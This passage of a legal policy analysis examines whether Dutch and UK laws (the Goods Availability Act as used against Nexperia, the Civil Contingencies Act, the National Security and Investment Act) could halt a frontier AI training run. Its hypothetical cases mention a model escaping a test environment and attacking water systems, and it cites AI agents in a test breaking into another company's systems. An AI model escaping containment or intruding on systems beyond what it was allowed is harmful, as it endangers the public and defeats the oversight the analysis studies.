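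This objection is stronger against an improvised Article 122 order than against a power that Parliament and the Council had agreed in advance. It also leaves out people in other countries who would be at risk from Mistral's model but have no vote in France. National accountability works well when the same voters bear the consequences of acting and of failing to act, which is often not the case with a frontier model.

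An EU law under Article 114 could let the Commission order a short suspension and require the country hosting the chips to enforce it. Governments would probably resist even this as an intrusion on national security, and the Commission would still depend on national officials to enter a data centre, such as French officials for one in France.

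## What does the Dutch intervention in Nexperia show?

In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself a veto over important decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia. It acted twelve days after it first heard reports that the company's chief executive was moving assets abroad. The case shows how quickly a European government can intervene in a company under an old statute. It is weaker evidence that a government could stop an AI project, because the order was meant to keep Nexperia's factories running. A court separately removed the chief executive. China retaliated within four days, and the resulting chip shortage stopped production at some of Nexperia's customers.

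### A law for keeping goods available

The Goods Availability Act (Wet beschikbaarheid goederen) dates from the Cold War and post-war reconstruction, as Erasmus School of Law's *The goods availability act* explains. The original text, Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), aimed to keep goods available in case of war, the danger of war or related extraordinary circumstances. Parliament has since broadened the circumstances in which the law can be used. Any minister may now issue an order they consider necessary to keep goods available "in preparation for emergencies".

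Verouden, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, asked the economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, which emergency had justified his order to Nexperia. He replied that a serious threat to Dutch economic security could count as an emergency, and that the Act required only that an emergency be conceivable, not that a specific one be expected. This threshold is lower than the "current or foreseeable" threat that French ministers need for a requisition.

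An order can forbid a company, without written permission, to alter goods, move them or change how it uses them. It can also require particular changes, forbid the company to consume or process the goods, or require it to maintain them. *Wet van 5 juli 1962* (Staatsblad, 1962) added a power to have goods examined. A minister can require compliance at a place outside the Netherlands. The state must compensate the company for any damage the order causes, and a special commission sets the amount if the two sides cannot agree.

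The 1952 text also gave ministers strong enforcement powers. Officials could enter premises, by force if necessary, and use the company's own equipment to prevent or undo a breach at its expense. Staff had to help. Ministers normally had to warn the company in writing first, but could skip this in urgent cases. Anyone who deliberately disobeyed risked up to two years in prison or a fine of 100,000 guilders, about €45,000. If a company disobeyed, prosecutors would charge the people who had ordered or directed the breach.

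According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025), no minister had invoked the Act since 1952.

### Twelve days from warning to order

Nexperia makes simple, inexpensive chips for cars, consumer electronics and telecommunications. Chinese investors bought it from the Dutch chip company NXP in 2017, and the Chinese electronics group Wingtech acquired a majority stake in 2019. In late 2023 Nexperia approached the economic affairs ministry to discuss security concerns about the company. Those talks were still going on when the new reports arrived.

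According to the timeline Karremans (2025) gave parliament in *Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn*, the ministry heard on 18 September 2025 that money, technology and intellectual property were moving improperly to a foreign company controlled and largely owned by Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. There were also advanced plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European factories and research sites. On 25 September, Karremans decided in principle to intervene. He consulted the prime minister and a few other ministers, and issued the order on 30 September.

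The order let Karremans block or reverse decisions that could harm the company, its future in Europe or the supply of its chips, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Nexperia could keep making and exporting chips as usual, but he could veto any attempt to move production equipment or know-how out of the group. Karremans wrote in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) that the order would last at most a year and that anyone affected could object.

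He kept the order confidential because he feared that a leak would hasten the transfers he wanted to prevent. The only public clue was a decree published in the official gazette on 1 October, which appointed ministry staff to supervise compliance with the Act but did not mention Nexperia (Karremans, *Aanwijzingsbesluit toezichthoudende ambtenaren Wet beschikbaarheid goederen*, 2025). The order became public on 12 October, after Wingtech disclosed it.

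### What the court did

On 1 October several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, to open an inquiry into how Zhang was running the business. The chamber provisionally suspended him by the next day. Karremans's timeline dates the suspension to 2 October, but his answer to Verouden and colleagues dates it to 1 October.

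After hearings on 6 and 7 October, the chamber confirmed the suspension and appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote. It also placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an independent manager, so Wingtech lost voting control. The chamber provisionally found good reasons to doubt that Nexperia was being run properly. A second letter to parliament, dated 19 November, lists the chamber's concerns: conflicts of interest, self-enrichment, risks to the group's finances and improper attempts to dismiss staff and fellow directors (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025).

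Press reports often treat these measures and the minister's order as the same thing. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) describes the Dutch government as having "briefly seized control" of the company. Karremans rejected that description in his November letter, since the order gave him a supervisory role and did not change the company's ownership or management.

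| Measure | Decision-maker | Date in 2025 | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods Availability Act order | Minister | 30 September | Minister can block or reverse company decisions |
| Provisional suspension | Enterprise Chamber | 1 or 2 October | Zhang loses his powers as chief executive |
| Export restrictions | Chinese government | 4 October | Nexperia's Chinese sites need licences to export |
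| Further court measures | Enterprise Chamber | 7 October | Wingtech loses voting control |

The order and the court case were legally separate, but each made the other more effective. The state joined the case as an interested party and supported the directors' requests. In *Beantwoording vragen over de situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia*, Karremans (2025) told parliament that the order reached foreign sites through head office's control over its subsidiaries, so the board's cooperation was very important. The possibility that the court would suspend Zhang made that cooperation more likely. Without the court case, Karremans would have had to rely on Zhang to enforce a veto over Zhang's own decisions.

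### China's restrictions and the chip shortage

Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain and ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where its factories cut them into chips, which they package and test. When China began requiring export licences for the Chinese sites on 4 October, it interrupted a step the European factories could not replace. Customers ran short of chips, and some had to stop their own production. Honda, for example, halted work at a car plant in Mexico in late October.

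Karremans has said that his order led to China's response. The timing fits, but the court had also suspended Zhang by then, so the dates alone cannot establish whether China was responding to the order, the suspension or both. The order itself did not create the shortage, since it allowed exports to continue from every site.

On 1 November the United States and China announced an arrangement to resume exports. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it. He explained that China appeared to be granting licences, that a suspension would help the diplomatic talks, and that Nexperia showed no sign of repeating the conduct that had worried him. The court's measures remained in place, and Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or know-how between its sites.

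In December he said he was keeping the order in reserve because the court was protecting the company's interests, which might differ from the public's. The one-year limit has since passed, and the government does not appear to have announced a renewal.

### The dispute in 2026

Suspending the order did not reunite the company. Its Chinese operations had stopped following instructions from head office in October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and Nexperia accused them of refusing to pay for wafers and opening unauthorised bank accounts. The Chinese operations have since been testing Chinese wafer suppliers. Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* reports that they also rebuilt their information systems after losing access to employee accounts in March. The intervention saved Nexperia's European factories if Karremans was right about Zhang's plans, but head office lost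 control of the Chinese ones.

In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation and left its earlier measures in force. The Chamber can dismiss directors and annul company decisions if the investigator's report leads it to find mismanagement. It does not appear to have made such a finding by early December.

In May, Wingtech filed a lawsuit in Dongguan, China, against Nexperia and three of its executives for 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. In August, the court froze up to 2.14 billion yuan of assets, including stakes in Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries, until August 2029 (The Standard, *Chinese court freezes 2.14 bln yuan of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case*, 2026). The freeze could make it hard to complete a settlement that divides the company before then.

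In November the Dutch and Chinese courts came into direct conflict. The Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*. The Dongguan court barred the defendants in a related case from selling or diluting shares in Nexperia.

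Nexperia has also sued Wingtech for $2 billion in Amsterdam, a claim Wingtech rejects (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*). The officials appointed by the Dutch court are looking for outside investors. Wingtech says these officials proposed that it keep the Chinese business and only a minority stake in the rest. The officials deny planning to divide the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

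By mid-November 2026, Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70% of their value since the start of the year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). The Goods Availability Act entitles companies to compensation for damage caused by an order, but probably not for losses caused by the court's measures.

The Dutch parliament does not appear to have amended the Act since the intervention. Taylor Wessing (2025) expected the government to extend the Netherlands' investment screening rules to six new categories, including certain AI technologies. That would help the government examine a takeover of an AI developer, but not a training run. A separate bill, the Dutch government's *Wijziging van de Coördinatiewet uitzonderingstoestanden*, would modernise emergency law and abolish the "limited state of emergency".

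### Could the Act stop a training run?

In one version of Case A, a Dutch developer is training an unreleased model at a data centre near Amsterdam. The building and the chips are clearly goods under the Act, but it is less clear whether the model's weights are. The 1952 definition expressly included intangible things, but the current one follows the Dutch Civil Code and covers physical things and property rights, according to the encyclopedia entry *Goods Availability Act*. A computer file doesn't fit neatly into either category, though the drive that holds it is a physical thing and any copyright in the model would be a property right. Karremans treated Nexperia's know-how and intellectual property as part of its means of production, which supports a broad reading of "goods", but no court appears to have ruled on the question.

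The Act's purpose is a bigger obstacle. A minister would have to show that stopping the run was necessary to keep goods available. The minister could argue that the finished model might attack factories or the power grid and interrupt essential supplies. But almost any serious danger threatens the supply of something, so this argument would turn a law about shortages into a general safety law. A more natural claim would be that the country needed the chips for cyber defence, but the government would then have to use them for that, as with a French requisition.

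Another difficulty is that an order forbidding a company to change how it uses its goods would keep a training run going if one were already under way. To stop the run, the minister would have to use the separate power to require changes and order the company to stop using its chips for it.

A veto over company decisions would work best before training starts, when the minister could stop managers from approving the budget or reserving the chips. Once the run is under way, it may continue for weeks without another decision that needs approval. The Nexperia order also allowed the minister to reverse decisions, so a similar order might cancel the original decision to train. But it would have to be much broader, because Karremans left regular production alone, and training models is part of an AI developer's regular production.

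If the developer ignored a valid order, the enforcement powers in the 1952 text would suit a halt well, because officials could enter the data centre and require the company's engineers to help them shut down the run. At a data centre abroad, the minister would depend on head office, and Nexperia's Chinese sites showed how easily local managers can stop following head office when their own government supports them.

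The Act fits two other AI problems better. If the developer's owner planned to send the weights or the chips to a company abroad, the minister could try to block the transfer much as Karremans did. The minister might also prevent a halt by forbidding a developer to withdraw a model that Dutch hospitals relied on, because keeping a service running is close to what the Act is for.

The Enterprise Chamber's measures would be more useful for stopping a training run, since a new chief executive could cancel it. But someone with standing has to ask for them. Directors at Nexperia had fallen out with the chief executive, whereas an AI developer's board might be united behind the run. Dutch law also allows the advocate-general, a public prosecutor at the appeal court, to request an inquiry in the public interest. Even then, the chamber would look mainly at whether the company was being run properly.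 It would have a reason to act if a reckless training run exposed the company to ruinous claims, but it has no general mandate to protect the public from a well-run company.

### A fast power and its costs

The argument for treating Nexperia as a model is that Karremans could act quickly and without approval from parliament or a court. He did so as a member of a caretaker government, in the middle of an election campaign, under a law that had not been used for more than 70 years. The government went from a decision in principle to a binding order in five days, and the company's production continued. A government with a suitable statute and a clear legal purpose could probably move as quickly against an AI developer.

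However, the ministry had been talking to Nexperia for almost two years, and Karremans was responding to specific reports of transfers that he said were already happening. Officials who are worried about a secret training run might have only a forecast to act on.

The case is also a warning about retaliation. The Netherlands acted to protect Europe's chip supply, but the retaliation left European manufacturers short of chips within weeks. Karremans maintains that doing nothing would have been worse, because Europe would have lost its last capacity to make this type of chip and become wholly dependent on other countries. He may be right, but nobody can test this. His ministry said it had considered possible consequences in advance, but he declined to say whether it had expected disruption at the Chinese factories or what it had prepared.

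The warning's relevance to AI depends on which country the developer's owner is from and what else that country controls. China could retaliate effectively because Nexperia's European wafers passed through Chinese factories. If a European government halted a project at an American-owned developer, the US government could restrict access to American chips, cloud services or models, and the June directive showed that it can cut off foreign users within a day. A halt at a European-owned company such as Mistral would give a foreign government less reason to respond.

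## Could UK ministers use the Civil Contingencies Act against an AI project?

UK ministers could probably use the Civil Contingencies Act to stop a training run in Britain, but only with specific evidence that the model was about to cause serious harm. A general warning that frontier models may become dangerous would probably not be enough. Ministers could make emergency regulations within a day, before Parliament had voted, and each set could last up to 30 days. No government appears to have used these powers since Parliament created them in 2004, so the courts have not had to decide how imminent a danger must be.

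### What counts as an emergency

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets the government make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws that can take effect before Parliament approves them. Section 19 defines an emergency as an event or situation that "threatens serious damage to human welfare" or to the environment. War or terrorism also counts if it threatens serious damage to the UK's security. The threatened damage must be to the UK or one of its nations or regions, but the event can happen abroad.

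An event or situation threatens human welfare only if it involves, causes or may cause at least one of these harms:

- loss of life, illness or injury
- homelessness or damage to property
- disruption of supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel
- disruption of communication systems, transport facilities or health services

A Secretary of State can add other supplies and services to the list if both Houses of Parliament agree.

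The government's 2003 draft bill also covered threats to political, administrative or economic stability. A joint committee of MPs and peers warned that the powers could undermine the constitution in the wrong hands, and the final Act left out those threats. An AI project would therefore not qualify as an emergency just because it threatened to put millions of people out of work or give one company enormous political influence.

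Section 21 sets three conditions for making regulations. An emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be "about to occur". New provision must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of the emergency, and the need for it must be urgent. Ministers can meet the necessity condition even if other legislation might serve the same purpose, provided that relying on that legislation, or finding out whether they could, would risk serious delay, or that it "might be insufficiently effective".

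### Who can act, and for how long

The King normally makes the regulations by Order in Council, a formal order that he approves on ministers' advice. A senior minister can make them without an Order if arranging one would cause a delay that might lead to serious damage or seriously obstruct efforts to prevent it. Under section 20, only the prime minister, a Secretary of State or the commissioners of the Treasury can do this, which excludes more junior ministers who attend cabinet.

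Whoever makes the regulations must describe the emergency in an attached statement and declare in it that the conditions are met and that the measures are proportionate and respect human rights.

Section 22 allows the regulations to do anything an Act of Parliament could. They can allow property to be requisitioned, confiscated or destroyed, with or without compensation. They can also prohibit travel, gatherings and "other specified activities", change existing Acts, and let officials issue orders, including spoken ones. Section 23 sets the main limits. The regulations cannot compel military service, ban strikes, or amend Part 2 itself or the Human Rights Act.

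The criminal penalties are light. Regulations can create offences only for breaking the regulations, disobeying an order made under them or obstructing someone who is carrying them out. Only the lower criminal courts can try these offences, and the maximum sentence is three months in prison or a "level 5" fine. A level 5 fine has had no upper limit in England and Wales since 2015, but in Scotland the maximum is £5,000.

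A senior minister must lay the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. If Parliament is away for more than five days, it must be recalled. Approved regulations expire after 30 days at most, though the government can make new ones.

If a minister made regulations on Monday 11 January 2027 and laid them the same day, both Houses would have to approve them by the end of Sunday 17 January. Even if approved, they would expire at the end of 9 February. To stop a training run for 90 days, the government would need three sets of regulations, each approved by both Houses. The government has no majority in the House of Lords, which could end the halt by refusing approval.

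### Why no government has used the powers

In July 2026 Angela Eagle, the security minister, told a House of Lords committee that she did not think the emergency powers had "ever been used in this form" and hoped that would remain the case. Roger Hargreaves, who runs the Civil Contingencies Secretariat in the Cabinet Office, agreed (National Resilience Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). He traced the powers to the Emergency Powers Act 1920, which made the regulation-making powers of the First World War permanent. Governments proclaimed an emergency under that Act 12 times, during industrial disputes, the last time in 1973.

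Ministers did not use the 2004 Act in the Covid-19 pandemic, although it seemed an obvious occasion to do so. They imposed the first lockdown in England under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, and Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs in March 2020 that the government had known about the problem too early for it to count as an emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act. He said somebody might challenge ministers in court if they used emergency regulations when they had time to pass a bill.

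Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, argued in October 2020 that the government had avoided the Civil Contingencies Act because of its stricter parliamentary controls. Under the emergency procedure in the 1984 Act, ministers had 28 days to get Parliament's approval, and the regulations did not expire after 30 days. The legal scholars Clive Walker and Andrew Blick argued that ministers should have used the Civil Contingencies Act. The House of Commons' Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee suggested that it could have served as a stopgap, giving Parliament more time to examine the coronavirus bill. The Court of Appeal, however, upheld the use of the 1984 Act in December 2020.

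Others doubt that the Act's powers are strong enough for the worst emergencies. Mason writes in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that they are widely regarded as inadequate for war. Hargreaves told the National Resilience Committee that the government would probably ask Parliament for separate powers in a war.

In 2020, ministers had a public health law that they could use immediately against the pandemic, but the UK has no comparable law for stopping a training run. The necessity condition would therefore be easier to meet in an AI emergency. Rees-Mogg's reasoning would make the Act harder to use, since experts have been warning ministers about advanced AI for years. But his view is stricter than the wording of the Act, which requires the need for new provision to be urgent and does not require the problem to be new. A government that had known about frontier AI for a decade could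 still urgently need new powers if it learned that a particular model was out of control.

### Case A: Google DeepMind's unreleased model

Suppose Google DeepMind is halfway through a training run at a data centre in Hertfordshire, with its engineers working from London. The AI Security Institute tests a saved copy and finds that the model can break into the control systems of British water companies.

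The harm would fit easily within section 19, which lists disruption to water supplies. The government already treats such attacks as a serious risk. In July 2026 it added cyber attacks on water infrastructure, police communications and national data infrastructure to the National Risk Register, its public list of possible emergencies, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems*. An attack on data infrastructure fits the Act less easily. Section 19 does not list cloud computing separately, so ministers would have to show that an outage might disrupt something it does list, such as banking or hospitals.

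Ministers would also need evidence of how the harm might happen, because a model that could attack a water company does not threaten one while it remains securely contained. For example, the institute might find that the model had escaped from a test environment, or the intelligence agencies might learn that a hostile state was about to steal its weights. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed that AI agents in a test can get into another company's systems, but not that they would cause damage on the scale that section 19 requires.

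The hardest condition to meet is that the emergency must at least be "about to occur". Whether ministers could meet it depends on what they say the emergency is.

If the emergency is the attack on the water supply, ministers must show that it is close. They might succeed if the model had already probed a water company's network, or if DeepMind planned to give it internet access the following week. They would probably fail if the institute could say only that the finished model might escape at some point.

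Ministers would do better to argue that the emergency is the situation in the data centre. Section 19 covers a situation that "threatens" serious damage, so an emergency can exist before any damage happens. A cracking dam can be an emergency before water reaches the town. Similarly, a dangerous model with failing containment could be an emergency that is already occurring, even if nobody knows when the model will escape. The power to make regulations for "preventing" an aspect or effect of an emergency also supports early action.

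This argument is strong when there is evidence that containment is failing. But if the mere possibility of disaster were enough, ministers could govern any hazardous industry by emergency regulation. A nuclear power station or a laboratory that handles lethal viruses may also cause loss of life, yet neither is a permanent emergency. A court would probably look for some sign that the danger had risen above its usual level.

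Officials have often described the danger from AI as more distant. The House of Lords Library quotes the head of MI5, the domestic security service, as warning of "potential future risks" from autonomous systems that may evade human control. In February 2026 an MP asked Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control over AI. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security* (2026) records his reply that the 2025 edition referred to AI as a "chronic risk", meaning a lasting problem rather than a sudden event. DeepMind's lawyers could quote both statements against the government.

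Later statements sound more urgent. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said it seemed "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain's cyber defences would be breached (LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*). That would help show that the government took the threat seriously. But he did not say when a breach would happen or which model would cause it, and a breach might do none of the damage listed in section 19. The AI Security Institute's November letter, in which its experts called themselves "highly uncertain", has the same weakness. Ministers would still need a fresh assessment of DeepMind's model.

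To show that regulations were necessary, ministers should first ask DeepMind to pause the run. If the company agreed and officials could verify the pause, regulations would be hard to justify. If it refused or replied too slowly, ministers could argue that they had no other clear power to stop the run. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer and critic of the government's position, made the same point in September, when he told Parliament that the government lacked a clear statutory power to order an emergency shutdown and proposed one, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026).

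The remaining condition is urgency, so ministers would need a date by which it would be too late to act, such as the day DeepMind planned to connect the model to the internet or use it in its own research. If that date were two months away, DeepMind could ask why the government had not gone to Parliament for an ordinary law, since in April 2025 Parliament passed an Act giving ministers control over British Steel's blast furnaces in one day. Section 21 compares emergency regulations only with existing legislation, so the possibility of a new Act would not prevent ministers from making regulations, but it would make their claim of urgency less convincing.

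### A regulation to stop one training run

If the conditions were met, the regulations could be short. They might contain the following:

1. **Statement.** The minister identifies the model, summarises the test results and the failure of containment, and makes the declarations that section 20 requires.
2. **Area.** The regulations apply in London and the East of England, so that they cover both the engineers and the data centre.
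3. **Ban.** Nobody may continue, restart or assist the training of the named model, at the site or remotely.
4. **Preservation.** DeepMind must keep the latest saved copy and all its records in secure storage, and may not move or copy the weights without permission.
5. **Directions.** The Secretary of State may order DeepMind or the data centre's operator to disconnect machines, cut their power or give the AI Security Institute access for testing.
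6. **Entry.** Authorised officials may enter the site and take control of the machines if anyone disobeys.
7. **Offences.** Disobeying the regulations or obstructing officials carries up to three months in prison or a level 5 fine.
8. **Coordinators.** A senior minister must appoint one for each of the two regions, as section 24 requires.
9. **Expiry.** The regulations lapse after 30 days, or earlier if the government revokes them.

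The ban in item 3 makes the Act better suited to a halt than the French and Dutch laws discussed earlier. A French minister would have to claim that the state needed Mistral's chips, and a Dutch minister would have to claim that a halt would keep goods available. British ministers could prohibit the training itself, because section 22 lets them ban specified activities. They could also have the weights destroyed, but that would be harder to defend as proportionate, because secure storage would remove most of the danger and could be reversed.

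The criminal penalties would matter less to a company as large as Alphabet than the power to enter the building and switch off the machines. That power would not extend to Alphabet's machines abroad, and engineers in California could take over a training run on those machines from DeepMind's staff in London.

The Act would be easier to use if an AI system were already doing damage, because ministers would not have to predict an emergency. If people were using a model on sale in Britain to disable hospital computers, as in the earlier example of Mistral, ministers could order the developer to suspend the service, or order British data centres to stop running it. They could also order internet providers to block a foreign developer's service, although users might get round this.

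Thirty days would give the AI Security Institute some time to examine the model, but might not be long enough to make it safe. The government could use the time to pass an ordinary law with a longer suspension and a proper appeal process, much as the Commons committee suggested for the pandemic.

A Secretary of State could probably sign the regulations within hours of receiving the evidence if a draft were ready. Otherwise, lawyers would have to define the model, the site and the banned activity while the run continued. According to IBTimes UK, the Cabinet Office is updating the War Books, its classified emergency plans, for the first time since 2004. The government has not said whether the plans include draft regulations for an AI emergency.

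### What ministers said about AI emergencies in 2026

No minister appears to have said publicly in 2026 that the government would use the Civil Contingencies Act to stop an AI project. In February an MP or peer asked how the government was coordinating preparations for a loss of control over AI. In a written answer on 5 March, published by Parallel Parliament, Narayan acknowledged that many experts took the possibility seriously and pointed to the AI Security Institute's research. In a June debate on national emergencies, the Labour MP Alex Sobel said AI and data centres were one of two areas that needed agility and long-term planning (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026).

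Ministers spoke more forcefully in the autumn. "We will use every power at our disposal", Narayan said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October. That would naturally include the Civil Contingencies Act, though he did not name it. He advised developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but he did not order them to comply or address training. The announcement also said that officials were working out how to respond to AI-agent incidents, which could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

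Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ITPro that the October package contained "no new regulatory power" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). The government had already rejected calls for a dedicated power to shut down AI systems. If an emergency arose before Parliament passed a new law, ministers would have to rely on the Civil Contingencies Act or other existing powers.

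The government's review of the Act, due to report in 2027, may address part of the problem. Officials are considering whether the state needs to be able to step in "if a business is doing something that might lead to an emergency". Hargreaves, the official responsible for the Act, described this work to the National Resilience Committee. He was talking about businesses in general and did not mention AI, but his description fits Case A closely. It also suggests that he is not sure the Act's present powers allow ministers to intervene early enough.

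## What can UK ministers do under investment and other existing laws?

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, UK ministers can impose a binding order on a company on the day they decide to examine a takeover or investment. They need neither an emergency nor a vote in Parliament. But the Act applies only when somebody gains control of a company or an asset, so ministers cannot use it to stop a developer that is just training a model with its own staff and machines. Other laws could stop a developer from using certain data, sending technology abroad or running unlawful tests, but none clearly covers training itself.

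### What counts as gaining control

Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, an investor can gain control of a company without holding a majority. It gains control when its shares or votes rise above 25% or 50%, or reach 75%. It also gains control when its votes let it pass or block any class of company resolution, or when it becomes able "materially to influence" the company's policy. A 15% shareholder with a seat on the board might meet the last test. The Act also covers foreign companies that operate in the UK or supply goods or services to people there.

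The Act also covers assets, which include land, physical goods, and ideas or information with economic value. It lists algorithms, source code and software among its examples of the last group, so model weights fit this definition more easily than they fit the Dutch law used against Nexperia. Someone gains control of an asset by acquiring a right to use it, or to use it more than before.

In 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, an investor must notify the government before crossing one of the share or voting thresholds. A deal completed without approval is void. Investors who gain only material influence, or who buy assets, do not have to notify the government, but ministers can still examine those deals.

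The AI category currently covers companies that research AI, or develop products that use it, for one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; and cyber security. A frontier developer probably qualifies through its cyber security work. In March 2026 the government decided to limit the category to companies that create or modify AI systems, excluding those that only use another company's AI under licence. The UK Government's consultation response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), also records a proposal to add work that creates or improves AI capabilities, which would describe frontier development more directly.

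KPMG's *What is in what is out* says the government expects the narrower definition to reduce notifications by only one to ten a year. Separate changes would bring more data centres into scope, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). These changes require secondary legislation, which the government promised for 2026, but they do not appear to have taken effect by early December.

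### From call-in to final order

A minister can "call in" an acquisition, which means examining it for risks to national security. The minister must reasonably suspect that an acquisition has happened, is in progress or is being contemplated, and that it may create such a risk. The minister doesn't have to wait for the investor to notify the government. If the deal has already happened, the minister must call it in within six months of learning about it, and normally within five years of the deal itself.

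Suppose a British start-up is training a frontier model, and an overseas fund notifies the government on 11 January 2027 that it plans to buy 30% of the company. If the minister used all the time available, the case would run as follows.

| Step | Working days after notice | Date in 2027 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund notifies the government | 0 | 11 January | Mandatory before completion |
| Government accepts the notice | 11 | 26 January | Typical time in 2025–26; the Act sets no fixed limit |
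| Minister calls in the deal | 40 | 8 March | Last day of the 30-working-day review |
| Initial assessment ends | 69 | About 20 April | 30 working days, counting the day of call-in |
| Additional assessment ends | 114 | About 24 June | 45 more working days |

The assessment period pauses while the minister waits for information, and the minister and the investor can agree to extend it. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) gives a median of 122 working days from notification to a final order. A 90-day training run that began on the day of the notice would have finished by mid-April.

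An interim order can come much sooner. Under section 25 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, the minister can make one at any point in the assessment, which begins on the day of the call-in, and the order takes effect at the time set in it. In this example, the minister could call in the investment and bind both companies on 11 January, without hearing them first. The order could last until the assessment ended. If the assessment took 75 working days, or about 15 weeks, the order could cover the whole training run.

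However, an interim order may only prevent, reverse or limit action that might prejudice the minister's examination of the deal. Ashurst's *UK national security and investment control regime* describes such orders as a way to hold merging businesses separate. The minister could easily forbid the start-up from giving its weights or source code to the fund. To justify stopping the training run, the minister would have to explain how the run itself could make a later decision on the deal ineffective. That might be possible if the fund were entitled to every saved copy of the model, but a ban on sharing the copies would solve that problem with less disruption.

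A final order can go further. To make one, the minister must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the acquisition creates a national security risk, and must reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate. The order can require people to do or not do particular things, or appoint someone to run or supervise the company's activities. It lasts until a date the minister sets or until the minister revokes it, and Parliament does not have to renew it. Both kinds of order can govern the overseas conduct of British companies and of foreign companies doing business in Britain.

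Disobeying either kind of order is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, compared with three months under emergency regulations. Alternatively, the minister can fine a business up to 5% of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher, and add a daily penalty of up to 0.1% of turnover or £200,000. A company with a turnover of £20 billion could face a fine of £1 billion plus £20 million a day. Turnover includes that of businesses the company controls but not that of its parent, so an order addressed to Google DeepMind should also name Alphabet.

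### How ministers have used the Act

In the year to March 2026, the government received 1,324 notifications, called in 60 acquisitions and made nine final orders. Eight orders allowed deals to proceed with conditions, and one blocked a deal. AI fell from fourth to sixth among the sectors with the most notifications, according to A&O Shearman's *Business as usual?*. At least one call-in must have involved AI, because Clifford Chance reports that every sector except synthetic biology featured in one. Clifford Chance does not list AI among the sectors involved in final orders.

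The conditions can restrict a company's research. In a deal involving fire-safety devices, A&O Shearman describes a ban on developing internet-connected device technology, or marketing such devices, in partnership with companies from countries outside an approved list. This wording leaves unclear whether the company could still develop the technology alone. Either way, the government treated product development as something it could restrict on national security grounds. Other orders that year required companies to keep capabilities in the UK, change how they were governed or protect their data.

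Ministers can also undo a completed deal. In November 2022, they ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of a semiconductor factory in Newport, Wales, 16 months after the company had taken full ownership of it.

The Act applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. Of the nine final orders in 2025–26, five involved acquirers linked to the UK, three involved acquirers linked to China and two involved acquirers linked to the United States. Some acquirers had links to more than one country.

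### A training run without an acquisition

In Case A, Google DeepMind is training an unreleased model. Google bought the company in 2014, but the Act covers only acquisitions since 12 November 2020. As long as DeepMind uses its existing staff and machines, nobody gains control of anything, so the minister has no acquisition to call in.

Even a new acquisition might not let a minister stop the training, because a final order must address a risk that arises from the acquisition. If the start-up's model would be just as dangerous without the overseas fund's money, the minister could not use the fund's investment as grounds for an order.

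**A new investor** would give the minister the strongest case for intervening if its money or influence changed the project, for example if it was funding a much larger training run or wanted the company to drop its safety tests. The minister could then approve the investment on condition that the company seek consent for runs above a certain size. Frontier developers raise money often, so such opportunities should recur at independent companies. They would be rare at DeepMind, which gets its money from Alphabet. Moving DeepMind between two Alphabet subsidiaries could count as an acquisition, but the minister would struggle to show that the move created a risk while the ultimate owner stayed the same. The government also plans to exempt genuine internal reorganisations from mandatory notification, according to Mondaq's *The National Security And Investment Act 2021*.

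**A licence of model weights** falls more clearly within ministers' powers, because the company receiving the weights gains the right to use an asset. Ministers could block the licence even if no shares changed hands. In July 2022, they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. HFW's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* lists the case by the names of the university's SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 sensors. Blocking a licence would keep the model from one recipient, but the developer could continue training and using it.

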